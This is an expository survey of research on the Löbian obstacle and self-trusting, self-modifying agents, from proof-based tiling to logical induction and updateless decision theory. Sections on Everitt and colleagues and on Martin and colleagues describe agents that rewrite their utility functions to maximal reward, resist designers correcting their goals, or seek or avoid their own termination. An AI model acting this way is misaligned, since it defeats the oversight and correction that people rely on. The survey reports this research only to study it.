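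For these reasons, *a simple model of the loebstacle* describes the successful case as fragile and expresses doubt that such arguments can be a foundation for trust between an agent and its successors. The difficulty does not come from Löb's theorem itself or from the model's assumption of unlimited computing power. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) presents a version of the theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed, and applies it to programs that write proofs about themselves and one another.

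### Borrowing from the theory of cooperation

Löb's theorem had already produced a kind of trust between programs in game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In one variant, the players are programs that can read each other's source code. A program might cooperate only with an exact copy of itself, but then a trivial difference in the code would prevent cooperation. A more flexible program cooperates whenever PA proves that its opponent will. If PA proved that two such programs cooperate, each would find the proof and cooperate, so by Löb's theorem they do. The argument has the same form as the proof of Claim 2.

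In June 2017 the forum user cousin_it argued, in *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, that approving a successor and cooperating with a stranger are both hard because an agent must rely on another agent too complex for it to understand fully. If so, any good theory of cooperation between AIs should also be a theory of stable self-modification. A commenter replied that the cases differ because a stranger can present false source code, whereas an agent knows the goals of whatever it builds. That makes self-modification easier in one respect, but the Löbian obstacle arises even when the agent has read all of its successor's code.

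A companion post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, applies the idea to a small example. A program X is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y, whose source code it can read, as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to the chocolate and so does every program it accepts, every program those programs accept, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser. X can determine whatever PA proves.

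A program that takes the chocolate and refuses every successor is a winner, but it can never improve. One that accepts only exact copies of itself is also a winner, but it would reject a copy with one variable renamed. A third program accepts Y if PA proves that Y is a winner. This program is also a winner, but it rejects itself because of the Löbian obstacle.

cousin_it first tried a conditional rule: accept Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X passes its own test, since the conditional is trivial when Y is X. Unfortunately every other program passes as well. Call the conditional S. If PA proves S, X accepts Y, and by the definition of a winner, X can then be a winner only if Y is one. That is S again. PA therefore proves □S → S, and by Löb's theorem it proves S, whatever Y may be. The shortcut that gave the agents in Claim 2 a justified trust in one another here makes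 X accept every loser.

The repaired rule counts steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses the chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses the chocolate, and so on. X accepts Y if PA proves the following:

*For every n, if X cannot lose in n steps, then Y cannot lose in n steps.*

1. X takes the chocolate, so it cannot lose in one step.
2. If what PA proves is true, no Y that X accepts can lose in one step.
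3. X therefore cannot lose in two steps, so no Y that it accepts can lose in two steps either.
4. The argument repeats for every number of steps, so X is a winner.

X accepts itself and every program that PA proves to be a winner. The earlier problem does not recur, because the definitions now differ by one step. If X accepts Y and cannot lose in n + 1 steps, this implies only that Y cannot lose in n steps, which is weaker than the rule requires. PA therefore has no general way to derive the rule's condition from "X accepts Y", so Löb's theorem does not apply. Parametric polymorphism also relies on a shift of one step, though cousin_it was unsure whether the two constructions were related.

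Someone the post calls only Wei suggested another rule, under which X accepts Y if PA proves that Y always takes the chocolate and accepts only programs that X would accept. Every later program in the chain is then one that X would have accepted, so they all take the chocolate. cousin_it found a program that passes the step-counting rule but fails this one.

### Does comparison remove the dependence on order?

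The step-counting rule runs one proof search for each successor, so there is no order of actions to get right. X also only has to prove that Y is no closer to losing than X is, not that Y is safe in absolute terms. A flaw in PA that would ruin Y may ruin X as well.

The dependence on order returns, however, if a program uses a proof search to decide whether to take the chocolate. Suppose a program Y refuses the chocolate if PA proves a contradiction, takes it otherwise, and accepts no successors. Y resembles an agent that checks exploding first. If PA is consistent, Y always takes the chocolate and is a winner. X takes the chocolate unconditionally, so to accept Y it would need a proof that Y takes it too. That would prove PA consistent, which PA cannot do if it is consistent, so X rejects Y. A version of X that made the same check as Y would accept Y, because PA can prove that they either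 both take the chocolate or both refuse it. An agent using this comparison can trust a successor that shares its weaknesses but not one that adds a new weakness, even if that weakness never has any effect.

An agent also can't justify continuing just by knowing that its successor is no more likely to explode than it is. In the game with three choices, agent n needs a proof that continuing yields at least some amount above the 0 it gets by quitting. This issue doesn't arise in the chocolate problem, because the agent there loses nothing by refusing all successors.

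James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) repairs the chocolate problem differently, by changing the definition of a good program. A program is now good if it takes the chocolate and PA proves, of every successor it accepts, that the successor is good in this same sense. Payor's program accepts Y if PA proves that Y is good. To approve itself, it must show that whenever PA proves a successor good, PA proves that successor good. This is trivially true, so the program accepts itself without needing the soundness schema. Someone who trusts PA can also conclude that every program in the chain takes the chocolate.

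The agent now proves that each successor will come with a safety proof when the time comes, instead of proving in advance that all of them will be safe. Payor did not regard the idea as new, and he called the result brittle because it works only where the successor runs its own proof search at exactly the right point. His program rejects a program that accepts a successor after proving only that a proof of the successor's goodness exists, because approving it would require an instance of the soundness schema after all.

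## Probabilistic self-trust and when quitting is the better bet (2013 to 2016)

An agent that weighs probabilities can continue without ruling out a later mistake. It has to judge how likely the mistake is, and it should stop if the risk is high enough.

Suppose an agent works in steps, and before each step it can stop for a payoff of 0. A step that goes well pays 1. With probability ε the agent errs instead, which costs 1,000 and ends the run. On average, one more step is worth

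(1 − ε) × 1 − ε × 1,000 = 1 − 1,001ε,

which is positive exactly when ε is below 1/1,001.

The threshold is the same however many steps remain, because an agent that gets through one step faces the same bet at the next. An agent that never chooses to stop completes 1/ε − 1 good steps on average before it errs and loses 1,000, so its average total is 1/ε − 1,001. If ε is 1/10,000, that total is 8,999. The agent is almost certain to cause the loss eventually, but it is still right to continue because it earns 9,999 on average first.

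| Chance of error at each step | Value of one more step | Value of never stopping | Better choice | Proof-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, but the agent cannot prove it | 1 | Grows without limit | Continue | Stops |
| 1/10,000 | 0.90 | 8,999 | Continue | Stops |
| 1/1,001 | 0 | 0 | Tie | Stops |
| 1/100 | −9.01 | −901 | Stop | Stops |

The proof-based agent stops in every row because its provable lower bound for continuing is always −1,000. Stopping is the right choice in the last row, but the agent would have stopped at any level of risk. A reward for stopping also sways an agent that weighs probabilities much less. Raising the reward from 0 to 10 lowers its threshold only from 1/1,001 to 1/1,011.

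An agent that is unsure of ε has to consider how long it could run. Suppose it thinks ε is equally likely to be 0 or 1/100. The average is 1/200, so a single step is worth about −4, and an agent with only one step available should stop. With 901 steps available, continuing is slightly better than stopping, because the agent earns 901 if ε is 0 and loses a little less than 901 on average if ε is 1/100. Each early step is a bad bet on its own, but an agent that survives them learns that it is probably reliable.

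### Probabilities that refer to themselves

An outside observer could estimate ε by running a thousand copies of the agent and counting the failures. The agent itself has to assign probabilities to its own later conclusions, which may themselves be probabilities, and this leads to the hard problems that Christiano had mentioned to Wei Dai.

Exact self-knowledge, for example, leads to a contradiction. Let G be the sentence "you assign this sentence a probability less than 30%", and suppose a reasoner always knows its own probabilities exactly. If it gives G less than 30%, it knows that G is true and should give it 100%. If it gives G 30% or more, it knows that G is false and should give it 0. G is a relative of the liar sentence, "this sentence is false", which underlies Alfred Tarski's theorem, published in 1936, that a consistent language that can express arithmetic cannot define truth for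 its own sentences.

In March 2013, MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced what it called a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, which Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had found. They extended a formal language with a symbol P for the reasoner's own probabilities and required P to obey a *reflection principle*, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

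*If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.*

If the reasoner's probability for φ lies in an open interval, meaning one that excludes its endpoints, the reasoner is therefore certain that it does. P(G) can't be below 30%, because the reasoner would be certain of that and P(G) would be 100%. It can't be above 30%, because the reasoner would be certain that G was false and P(G) would be 0. But it can be exactly 30% without contradiction, because every open interval that contains 30% extends to both sides of it. The reasoner is then sure that P(G) lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, but unsure whether it is below 30%. Yudkowsky, who presented the result in the post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, described such a reasoner as giving a 30% chance to its probability being a tiny bit under 30% and a 70% chance to its being a tiny bit over.

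The four authors used a fixed-point theorem to prove that a suitable P exists for any consistent starting theory. According to Yudkowsky, they had spent a week showing that successive versions of Christiano's idea could not work, then, a day after the workshop was due to end, found one that did.

No program could compute P. A commenter on the post pointed out that no program can even give every theorem of PA a probability above one half and every sentence that PA refutes a probability below one half. Yudkowsky also warned that the Löbian obstacle remained. Nobody had yet worked through a case in which an agent used the new logic to approve a change to itself.

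The reasoner's trust in itself is also incomplete. It gives probability 1 to each particular statement that the principle requires, but probability 0 to the claim that the principle holds for every sentence. The reason can be seen from a second self-referential sentence, H, defined as "the probability of H is less than 1".

1. Suppose that P(H) is less than 1. By the reflection principle, the reasoner is certain of this. But this is what H expresses, so P(H) is 1, which contradicts the supposition.
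2. P(H) is therefore 1. H is false, and the reasoner is certain of it.
3. Being certain of H, the reasoner is certain that its probability for H is less than 1. If it also accepted the reflection principle in general, it would go through line 1 itself and reach a contradiction.
4. It therefore has to reject the general principle, although the principle is true.

Weaver had found the same gap in proof systems. Here too, certainty about each case does not help an agent that cannot foresee what its later self will conclude.

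The new logic also nearly repeats the procrastination paradox, in which nobody ever presses the button. Reflective oracles, a later construction derived from Christiano's logic, answer questions about what a program will probably output, even if the program itself consults the oracle. *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes a similar failure for these oracles.

Suppose each agent presses the button unless the oracle is certain that a later agent will press it. If the oracle were less than certain that the button would be pressed on or after some day, it would also be less than certain that the button would be pressed after that day. That day's agent would then press it, so the oracle would have been certain after all, which is a contradiction. The oracle must therefore be certain, for every day, that the button will be pressed on or after that day. This is consistent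 with no agent ever pressing the button, because the oracle's certainty leads each agent to wait.

An agent with accurate probabilities about itself can still make a bad decision and keep believing it was right. A reader of Yudkowsky's post gave an example in which K is the statement "the probability of K is less than 10%", so that P(K) is 10%. The agent can choose A, which pays 10 if K is false and 0 if K is true, or B, which pays 5. A is worth 9 on average.

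But suppose the agent is certain that it will choose B. The probability that it chooses A is then 0, or so close to 0 that the reflection principle doesn't limit what the agent believes about choosing A. It may believe that K would probably be true if it chose A, which makes A look worse than B. It chooses B, as it expected, and never finds out that A was better. An agent that was certain it would stop could likewise believe anything about what would happen if it continued.

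### What logical induction proves about self-trust

Three years later, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) described a computable algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities daily. The algorithm receives a slow stream of proved theorems and predicts what the stream will eventually contain.

The algorithm treats probabilities as prices. A share in the sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and the probability of φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the price of a share that day. A *logical inductor* is any sequence of prices that no efficient trading strategy can exploit. A strategy exploits the market if it makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, and it is efficient if a computer can work out each day's trades in polynomial time.

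This condition already produces a simple kind of self-trust. If the inductor kept pricing new sentences at 40 cents and their prices predictably rose to 60 cents later, a trader could gain 20 cents on each share by buying early and selling later. A logical inductor's prices cannot follow such a pattern forever, so its current probabilities come to match the probabilities it expects to assign later.

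The self-trust theorem is a stronger result of this kind. Take an efficiently computable sequence of sentences φₙ, with a threshold probability pₙ and a small positive margin δₙ for each. Let f(n) be a day later than n. The theorem uses a number Iₙ that measures whether the inductor will give φₙ a probability above pₙ on day f(n). If the later probability is at most pₙ, Iₙ is 0. If it exceeds pₙ by more than δₙ, Iₙ is 1. Between these two points Iₙ rises in a straight line. Then

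*Eₙ(1(φₙ) × Iₙ) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(Iₙ).*

Here Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if false, and ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks to 0 as n grows.

Suppose the threshold is 95% and the inductor now gives a 10% probability to later being more than 95% confident in φ. By the theorem, it must already give a probability of about 9.5% or more to the event that it becomes that confident and φ is true. Dividing by 10% gives the informal version: if the inductor learned that it would later give φ a probability above 95%, it would now give φ at least about 95%, even if φ looks unlikely today. The division also enlarges the error, so the informal version is less reliable when the inductor is unlikely to become that confident.

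The corresponding statement in a proof system is the soundness schema, which Löb's theorem blocks, and a similar paradox would rule out an exact version of the probabilistic statement. Let φ be "on the later day, the inductor will give φ less than 50%". If the inductor knew that it would later give φ exactly 50%, it should conclude now that φ is false, which conflicts with that later probability. The gradual rise in Iₙ avoids the paradox. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) says the theorem gives the present reasoner only limited-precision access to its later beliefs. If the inductor learns only that its later probability will be extremely close to 50%, it gives φ roughly 50% now. The open intervals in the 2013 reflection principle serve the same purpose.

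Logical induction also helps with the two-day problem, in which the agent's later self would do harm only if PA were inconsistent. Suppose the later self can search only for proofs up to some length. If PA is consistent, a logical inductor that reasons about PA comes to assign probability close to 1 to the claim that PA has no contradiction of up to g(n) symbols, for any computable function g. With enough time, its estimate of the risk falls below 1 in 10,001, and continuing becomes the better bet. A logical inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent theories long before anyone could find their contradictions, so it does more than assume consistency until a contradiction turns up.

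The probability a logical inductor assigns to the unrestricted claim that PA is consistent never approaches 0 or 1, and it need not even be high. The original two-day agent, whose later self can determine everything PA proves, depends on this claim, so it could still stop even if it used a logical inductor's probabilities.

Another difficulty is that the self-trust theorem holds only in the long run. Suppose the agent that earns 1 for each good step and loses 1,000 for an error will take a later step only if it then assigns a probability above 99.95% to the step going well. If the agent can rely on that later judgement today, the step has an expected value of at least 0.4995. But if today's estimate is off by a tenth of a percentage point, the probability could be 99.85%, and the expected value would be about −0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their bounds on the speed of convergence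 as poor, so the agent has no practical way to tell when the error has become small enough.

The theorem also concerns only beliefs, and a logical inductor takes no actions. A later self could correctly judge that an action would be disastrous and take it anyway because its goals had changed. Results about trust between agents that maximise expected utility came years later.

### How an agent values a changed self

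Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examined what changes an agent will make to itself when it knows exactly what each would bring about. In their model, one part of every action affects the world, and the other chooses the policy or utility function the agent will have at the next step, which can be its current one. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent weights later steps by successive powers of a discount factor γ below 1.

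The agent's behaviour depends on how it values the future:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions, whatever changes it makes.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and takes into account that the new policy will choose its actions.

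A chess program that earns utility for winning illustrates the difference. The program finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent makes the replacement because it then expects the maximum utility at every step, a total of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. After that, winning at chess no longer affects its utility. Everitt and colleagues warn that in the worst case the agent would act only to survive and keep receiving its new utility, though it might instead become indifferent to being shut down.

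An ignorant agent is indifferent to the bug because it calculates as if no change to itself affects what it will do later. It could therefore replace its policy with a useless one or damage its own hardware, which could end its operation by accident.

A realistic agent does not change its utility function, because its future self would then play worse chess and its present self values winning. Bill Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that changes itself only if it expects a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues dropped this condition and proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function.

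The proof goes step by step. Suppose the agent considers a new policy that would act worse after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, the new policy has strictly lower expected utility than the present one, and the agent does not adopt it. The result covers only situations the agent's actual choices can lead to, so a new policy may still be bad in situations the agent never reaches.

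This is a kind of self-trust, but the model assumes what the two-day agent could not prove. A realistic agent knows what each policy would do and starts with an optimal policy. Everitt and colleagues say an important next step is to study agents that have to learn what their self-modifications will do. They also point out that protecting the original goals is not always desirable, since a realistic agent would resist designers who tried to correct a mistake in its utility function. It might also remove its own tendency to explore if exploring lowered its expected utility.

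### Agents that seek or avoid their own end

In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent receives observations forever, so it can change itself but cannot die. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016), published the same year, defined death for AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of a reinforcement learner. AIXI, which no computer can run exactly, considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight and chooses actions that maximise its expected reward.

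The probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the probability of death. If the probabilities add up to 0.9, there is a 10% chance that no observation will arrive and the agent will never act again. They proved that an agent values death in this sense exactly as it would value a permanent state with a reward of 0. This value follows from adding up future rewards, because a dead agent receives none.

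Whether the agent seeks death then depends on whether its other rewards are above or below 0. Martin and colleagues first considered a version of AIXI that already knows its environment. If every reward is 0 or more, and some available action is worth more than 0, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death. If every reward is negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available.

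An agent that earns 0.5 at every step of its life prefers to live if death is worth 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes each step of life worth −0.5 but leaves death at 0, so the agent kills itself if it can. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this subtraction would not change the agent's choices. If the designer included death as an explicit state with its own reward, the subtraction would also lower that reward to −1, and the agent would still prefer to live.

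In this second case, the agent terminates itself because it expects a value below 0 even if it makes the best choice at every remaining step. It knows its environment and has no doubt that it will make those choices, so self-distrust is not the cause. A proof that its later self will choose well would keep the two-day agent running, but it would not change this agent's decision.

A designer could also keep the proof-based agent running by changing its rewards. In the game with steps, adding 1,001 to the payoffs of a good step and an error, while leaving stopping at 0, would make an error worth 1. The agent could then prove that continuing is better than stopping without trusting itself any more than before, because even an error would be worth more than stopping.

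Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safeguard, because an agent that received them would destroy itself once it became able to, before it could improve itself into a superintelligence. They acknowledge that such an agent would still be dangerous, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design problem. They also caution that agents people can build may behave differently from AIXI.

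Martin and colleagues then turned to the full AIXI, which has to learn how dangerous its environment is. AIXI can never observe its own death, so all its direct evidence comes from steps it survived. Each one makes it more confident that its environment is safe, even if the danger was real. They proved that, under mild conditions, its estimate of the risk on the path it actually follows falls to 0, whatever the true risk is. It may still believe that other actions would kill it. For example, if one action is always safe and another is jumping off a cliff, AIXI never jumps, and it learns nothing about the cliff from surviving.

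The same effect limits what an agent can learn about its own ε if an error ends its run. The agent in the earlier example thinks its error rate is equally likely to be 0 or 1/100. After 219 good steps, its estimate of the risk at the next step falls below 1/1,001, and it judges even a single further step worth taking. But of 1,000 agents whose true rate is 1/100, about 111 would get that far. They would all reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, although the next step would actually be worth −9.01 for each of them.

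## Redefining trust and proving it for expected-utility agents (2021 to 2026)

In the Löbian obstacle, trusting a reasoner means proving that everything it proves is true. An agent cannot trust itself in that sense, and the early repairs mostly changed the formal system so that the agent could come close. Morgan Rogers argued that the problem was the definition of trust. Abram Demski disagreed, but he later worked with a different definition himself, based on an agent's preferences.

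### Beliefs outside the logic

Morgan Rogers's *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* begins with the point that a formal system consists only of symbols and rules. To use it, an agent has to match the symbols with things in the world, and the rules preserve truth only if the match is right. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling can follow its logic perfectly and still draw false conclusions about a game. No proof inside the system can show that the match is right. Rogers compares this to David Hume's problem of induction, which is that logic alone gives no reason to expect an action to have its usual effect.

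Rogers therefore lets the agent believe, outside its logic L, that whatever L proves will turn out to be true. This belief covers proofs from any source, so the agent can rely on a proof an assistant gives it. The agent is not fully certain of the belief at first, and tests it. If a conclusion turns out to be false, the agent revises its rules, its match or its confidence.

In the discussion under the post, Demski asked what such an agent would do differently. If the belief never affects a decision, the agent behaves like the one in the 2013 paper. If the belief does affect decisions, the agent in effect reasons in a stronger system, L plus the claim that L is sound. It can then trust agents that reason in L, but it cannot trust agents that reason in the stronger system, including itself.

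In the two-day problem, the belief that PA is sound would let the agent continue on day 1. But if there were a day in between, the agent could not justify relying on its self on that day, which would use the same belief. The belief therefore extends the agent's trust by only one day.

Demski then distinguished an agent's *aliefs*, the axioms and theorems that guide its actions, from its *beliefs*, which it explicitly endorses. A proof-based agent acts on whatever L proves, so it alieves L, but by Gödel's theorem it can endorse only something weaker. If trusting another agent requires believing that agent's aliefs, a proof-based agent cannot trust a copy of itself.

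Rogers accepted Löb's theorem and the proofs in the 2013 paper but rejected this definition. Rogers argued that people trust their own reasoning, and that an agent that did not would waste time second-guessing itself, so a definition that rules out trusting oneself must be wrong. Rogers proposed that, when an agent's beliefs are sound, another agent only has to *alieve* them to trust it. What an agent endorses is always weaker than what it acts on, so two agents of the same design can trust each other in this sense.

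For Demski, trusting an agent means being willing to rely on it for tasks that matter. If both agents act only on proofs in L, the first cannot justify handing over the task, because it would have to prove that L is sound. If only the second is limited to proofs in L, it is the weaker successor that was already possible under the Löbian obstacle. Rogers considered it a separate problem whether an assistant would act well on its proofs.

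Like Weaver's assertibility, Rogers's definition suits an agent that receives proofs from an assistant. An agent that decides whether to keep running has to rely on a later action, and redefining trust does not change its choice unless its decision rule changes too. Demski later conceded that he was wrong to insist on a definition that forces the obstacle, since the 2013 paper claimed only that Löb's theorem naively seems to present one. He added that he still did not understand Rogers's approach.

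### A logic of belief without Löb's theorem

Another option is to change what an agent believes about its own beliefs. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, identifies four conditions that together produce Löb's theorem for belief:

- The language contains self-referential sentences.
- An agent that believes A and believes "if A, then B" also believes B.
- The agent believes every theorem of the logic.
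- If the agent believes A, it believes that it believes A. Logicians call this positive introspection.

An agent that meets all four conditions can believe "if I believe A, then A" only if it already believes A. The standard logic of belief includes the last three conditions and also requires that the agent never believe a contradiction. With self-referential sentences, this logic becomes inconsistent in the same way as an arithmetical system that proves its own consistency, and the agent believes that 0 = 1.

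Ahrenbach blocks the proof of Löb's theorem by removing positive introspection, which the proof uses to get from □L to □□L. Ahrenbach instead requires that an agent that believes A not also believe that it doesn't know A. Ahrenbach considers it overconfident to require that the agent believe it *knows* A. This stronger requirement would also bring positive introspection back, because whatever an agent knows it also believes.

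Ahrenbach also gives a small model in which Löb's theorem fails. The agent considers only one situation possible, and in it p is false and the agent does not believe p. "If I believe p, then p" is true in that situation, so the agent believes this conditional without believing p. But the model cannot contain the self-referential sentence used in Löb's proof, and the standard logic of belief allows the same model. The case for the new logic therefore depends on the missing introspection step.

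Removing introspection does not protect the part of the logic that deals with knowledge. Ahrenbach keeps the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true and the rule that an agent knows every theorem. Let D be the sentence "I do not know D".

1. If the agent knew D, D would be true, so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore does not know D.
2. This is what D expresses, so the logic has proved D.
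3. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows D, which contradicts line 1.

Philosophers call this argument the knower paradox. It shows that the logic is inconsistent if the language contains D, and Ahrenbach insists that a logic for human-like agents must allow self-referential sentences.

A belief can be false, so the same argument does not apply directly to belief, but it does apply if the agent believes "if I believe A, then A" for every sentence A. Let E be "I do not believe E". The agent reasons that if it believed E, E would be true, so it would not believe E. It concludes that it does not believe E, and therefore believes E. This reasoning uses only theorems, so the agent also believes that it believes E, which contradicts its earlier conclusion. The logic can therefore let an agent trust itself about some sentences, but it cannot include self-trust as a general axiom.

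The logic also does not model the choice to continue, because it contains no actions, payoffs or later times. Ahrenbach leaves for future research whether game-playing agents built on these logics would cooperate.

### Why Demski left the Löbian approach

When Demski looked for collaborators on tiling in 2024, he wrote that he knew of nobody else from the earlier work who was still pursuing it. He had lost interest in the Löbian approach because he thought results based on probability could be strong enough, with less suspicious-looking solutions. He also thought an agent was better described as maximising expected value than as searching for a proof that each action is safe. He believed researchers should prove safety properties of the whole system, show that those properties tile, and examine what happens when the assumptions are slightly wrong.

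He still thought arguments like Löb's might matter for cooperation between agents, but even there he hoped to replace Löb's theorem with a related result by James Payor.

A commenter asked whether researchers could avoid much of the difficulty by keeping the learning algorithm fixed and letting only the rest of the system improve. Demski was less optimistic, because researchers who don't understand what a learning algorithm produces can't rule out that it will produce an agent inside the system with its own views about self-improvement.

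In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues define an agent as trusting a later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. Trust therefore always depends on which modifications are available. An agent may trust its later self when it can adjust only a few of that self's decisions, but may stop trusting it after gaining the option to shut it down.

### Agents that would rewrite themselves

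Switching from proofs to expected utility does not guarantee trust. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, provided the agent would have paid on heads.

Once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss, so an agent that takes the result into account refuses. Before the toss, the same agent would rather be one that pays, because that is worth $45 on average, and it would rewrite itself to do so if it could. Without that change, its later self would reason correctly but act on the result of the toss, which the earlier self would not want.

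Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), from 2009, avoids this conflict. An updateless agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything, so it pays the $10 and has no reason to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues proved tiling results for two versions of UDT. Both versions use policies, which assign an action to every observation the agent might make. A self-modifying action also fixes what the agent will do after some other observation. For each such action, there is another that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot that can alter its circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to alter them.

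In the later version, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the payoff depends only on outward behaviour. Every policy that includes a self-modification then has the same payoff as some policy that behaves the same without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They found this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every choice, which leaves no later decision to trust, and because a powerful agent could not work out all its choices in advance.

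UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time and treats the agent's other choices as uncertain. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button, then forgets which one it pressed. It is told that this is its second turn and presses again. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing if the colors differ. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red and misses the $10. A UDT 1.0 agent could therefore want to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent, which would press green twice.

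The simplest theorem for UDT 1.0 assumes there are no such traps. Demski and colleagues criticise their own proof because the agent trusts itself only through "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good. They therefore proved another theorem, in which the agent reasons about how it will decide.

### Self-termination as a self-modification

The better theorem for UDT 1.0 has five assumptions:

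- *Limited self-modification:* a self-modifying action fixes exactly one other choice and does not trigger further self-modifications.
- *Fine-grained fairness:* forcing another choice is worth the same as performing the harmless twin and making that choice anyway.
- *Faith in joint argmax:* before it knows which later choice is best, the agent values the prospect of making that choice at least as highly as the choice deserves.
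- *Action coordination:* the later choice that looks best on its own also belongs to the best combination with the present choice.
- *Knowledge of the decision procedure:* the agent is certain that it will choose by its usual rule, though it need not know what it will choose.

An agent that switches itself off becomes one that never acts. Demski and colleagues do not draw conclusions about this case, so what follows is an inference from their assumptions. In the two-day problem, switching off on day 1 commits the agent to one later choice, doing nothing on day 2.

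1. By fairness, switching off is worth the same as pretending to and then doing nothing, which pays 0.
2. The best combination is to continue and then do good, which pays 100.
3. By the faith assumption, the agent values continuing at 100 or more if it will make the day-2 choice from the best combination, whichever that is.
4. By action coordination, its usual rule picks that choice on day 2.
5. The agent is certain that it will follow the rule, so it values continuing at 100 or more and does not switch itself off.

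This replaces the proof that the original two-day agent lacked. The agent must be certain that it will follow its rule, though it does not have to predict its later action. If it had a 1 in 100 chance of malfunctioning and destroying everything, continuing would be worth −9,901 and it should stop. The theorem would not apply in that case, because the last assumption would be false.

Line 3 needs the strongest assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and regard it as almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The assumption rules out the agent undervaluing its later choice, but not overvaluing it. An agent with far too much confidence in itself therefore satisfies the assumption, so the theorem does not distinguish justified trust from overconfidence.

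Fairness excludes some ordinary reasons for switching off. Suppose an idle agent uses $5 of electricity a day. Switching off then pays more than pretending to, although the agent does nothing useful in either case. A $10 offer to stop causes a similar problem if the payer inspects the machine and refuses to pay an agent that is only idle.

The limit on self-modification matters most for self-termination, because an off switch normally removes many later choices. Suppose the agent will face a lever on each of the next three days. It loses $500 if it pulls the lever every day, $1,000 if it pulls it on one or two days, and nothing if it never does. On each day, pulling the lever is the best choice if the agent expects to pull it on the other two. Disabling the lever for any one day would raise the loss to $1,000, so no single modification helps. Every pair of choices is also coordinated, given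 what the agent expects to do on the remaining day. But switching off before the first day would avoid any loss, so the agent would strictly prefer that if it could.

A UDT 1.1 agent avoids the trap because it compares whole policies and chooses never to pull the lever. It assigns equal value to switching off and staying idle. Both theorems show only that the agent does not *strictly* prefer to modify itself, so an agent whose best policy is to do nothing may still switch itself off.

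Demski and colleagues expect that later work can relax the limit, but not remove it for agents that learn. An agent cannot learn whether a permanent change was worthwhile, because it cannot see all the consequences in finite time. Self-termination is an extreme case, since the agent sees none of the consequences.

The agent in these theorems also has far more self-knowledge than a real one could have. Demski and colleagues suggest logical induction as a more realistic basis, but it works poorly for an updateless agent. A logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, because it has done little computation by then. If they made it seem likely that the agent's later self would cause a disaster, an updateless agent could commit itself to stopping based on an arbitrary guess.

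Demski and colleagues want the agent to use what it learns whenever doing so would benefit it. In a variant of the coin problem, the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay if the estimated chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the tosses it saw and pay. The researchers do not yet know how to build an agent that makes this distinction for what it learns by thinking.

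### When the agent misjudges its later choice

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a 2026 note, shows that the result in *Understanding Trust* still approximately holds when the faith assumption fails slightly. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most a fixed amount g, it never prefers a self-modification by more than g. This is because the proof in *Understanding Trust* uses the faith assumption only once, and no other step enlarges the error.

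When g = 30 in the two-day problem, the agent values continuing at $70 or more and still refuses to switch itself off. It might switch itself off without payment only if g reached 100, or for a $10 payment only if g reached 90.

The note then allows for doubts about whether the agent's choices are coordinated and whether it will follow its rule, and these errors also add up. With utilities between 0 and 1, a doubt of probability p about following the rule can lower the value of continuing by at most p. In the two-day problem the payoffs span 1,000,100, so a doubt of 1 in 10,001 can lower that value by 100. An agent that weighs probabilities stops at the same threshold of doubt.

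A fixed error could still lead to a bad decision every time, so *Tiling Without Omniscience* also considers an agent that faces the same choices repeatedly and learns from the payoffs. Under further assumptions, its average error falls to 0. The agent may still make mistakes, as long as they become rare enough. This guarantee is weak for self-termination, because a single mistaken shutdown leaves no later rounds to improve the average.

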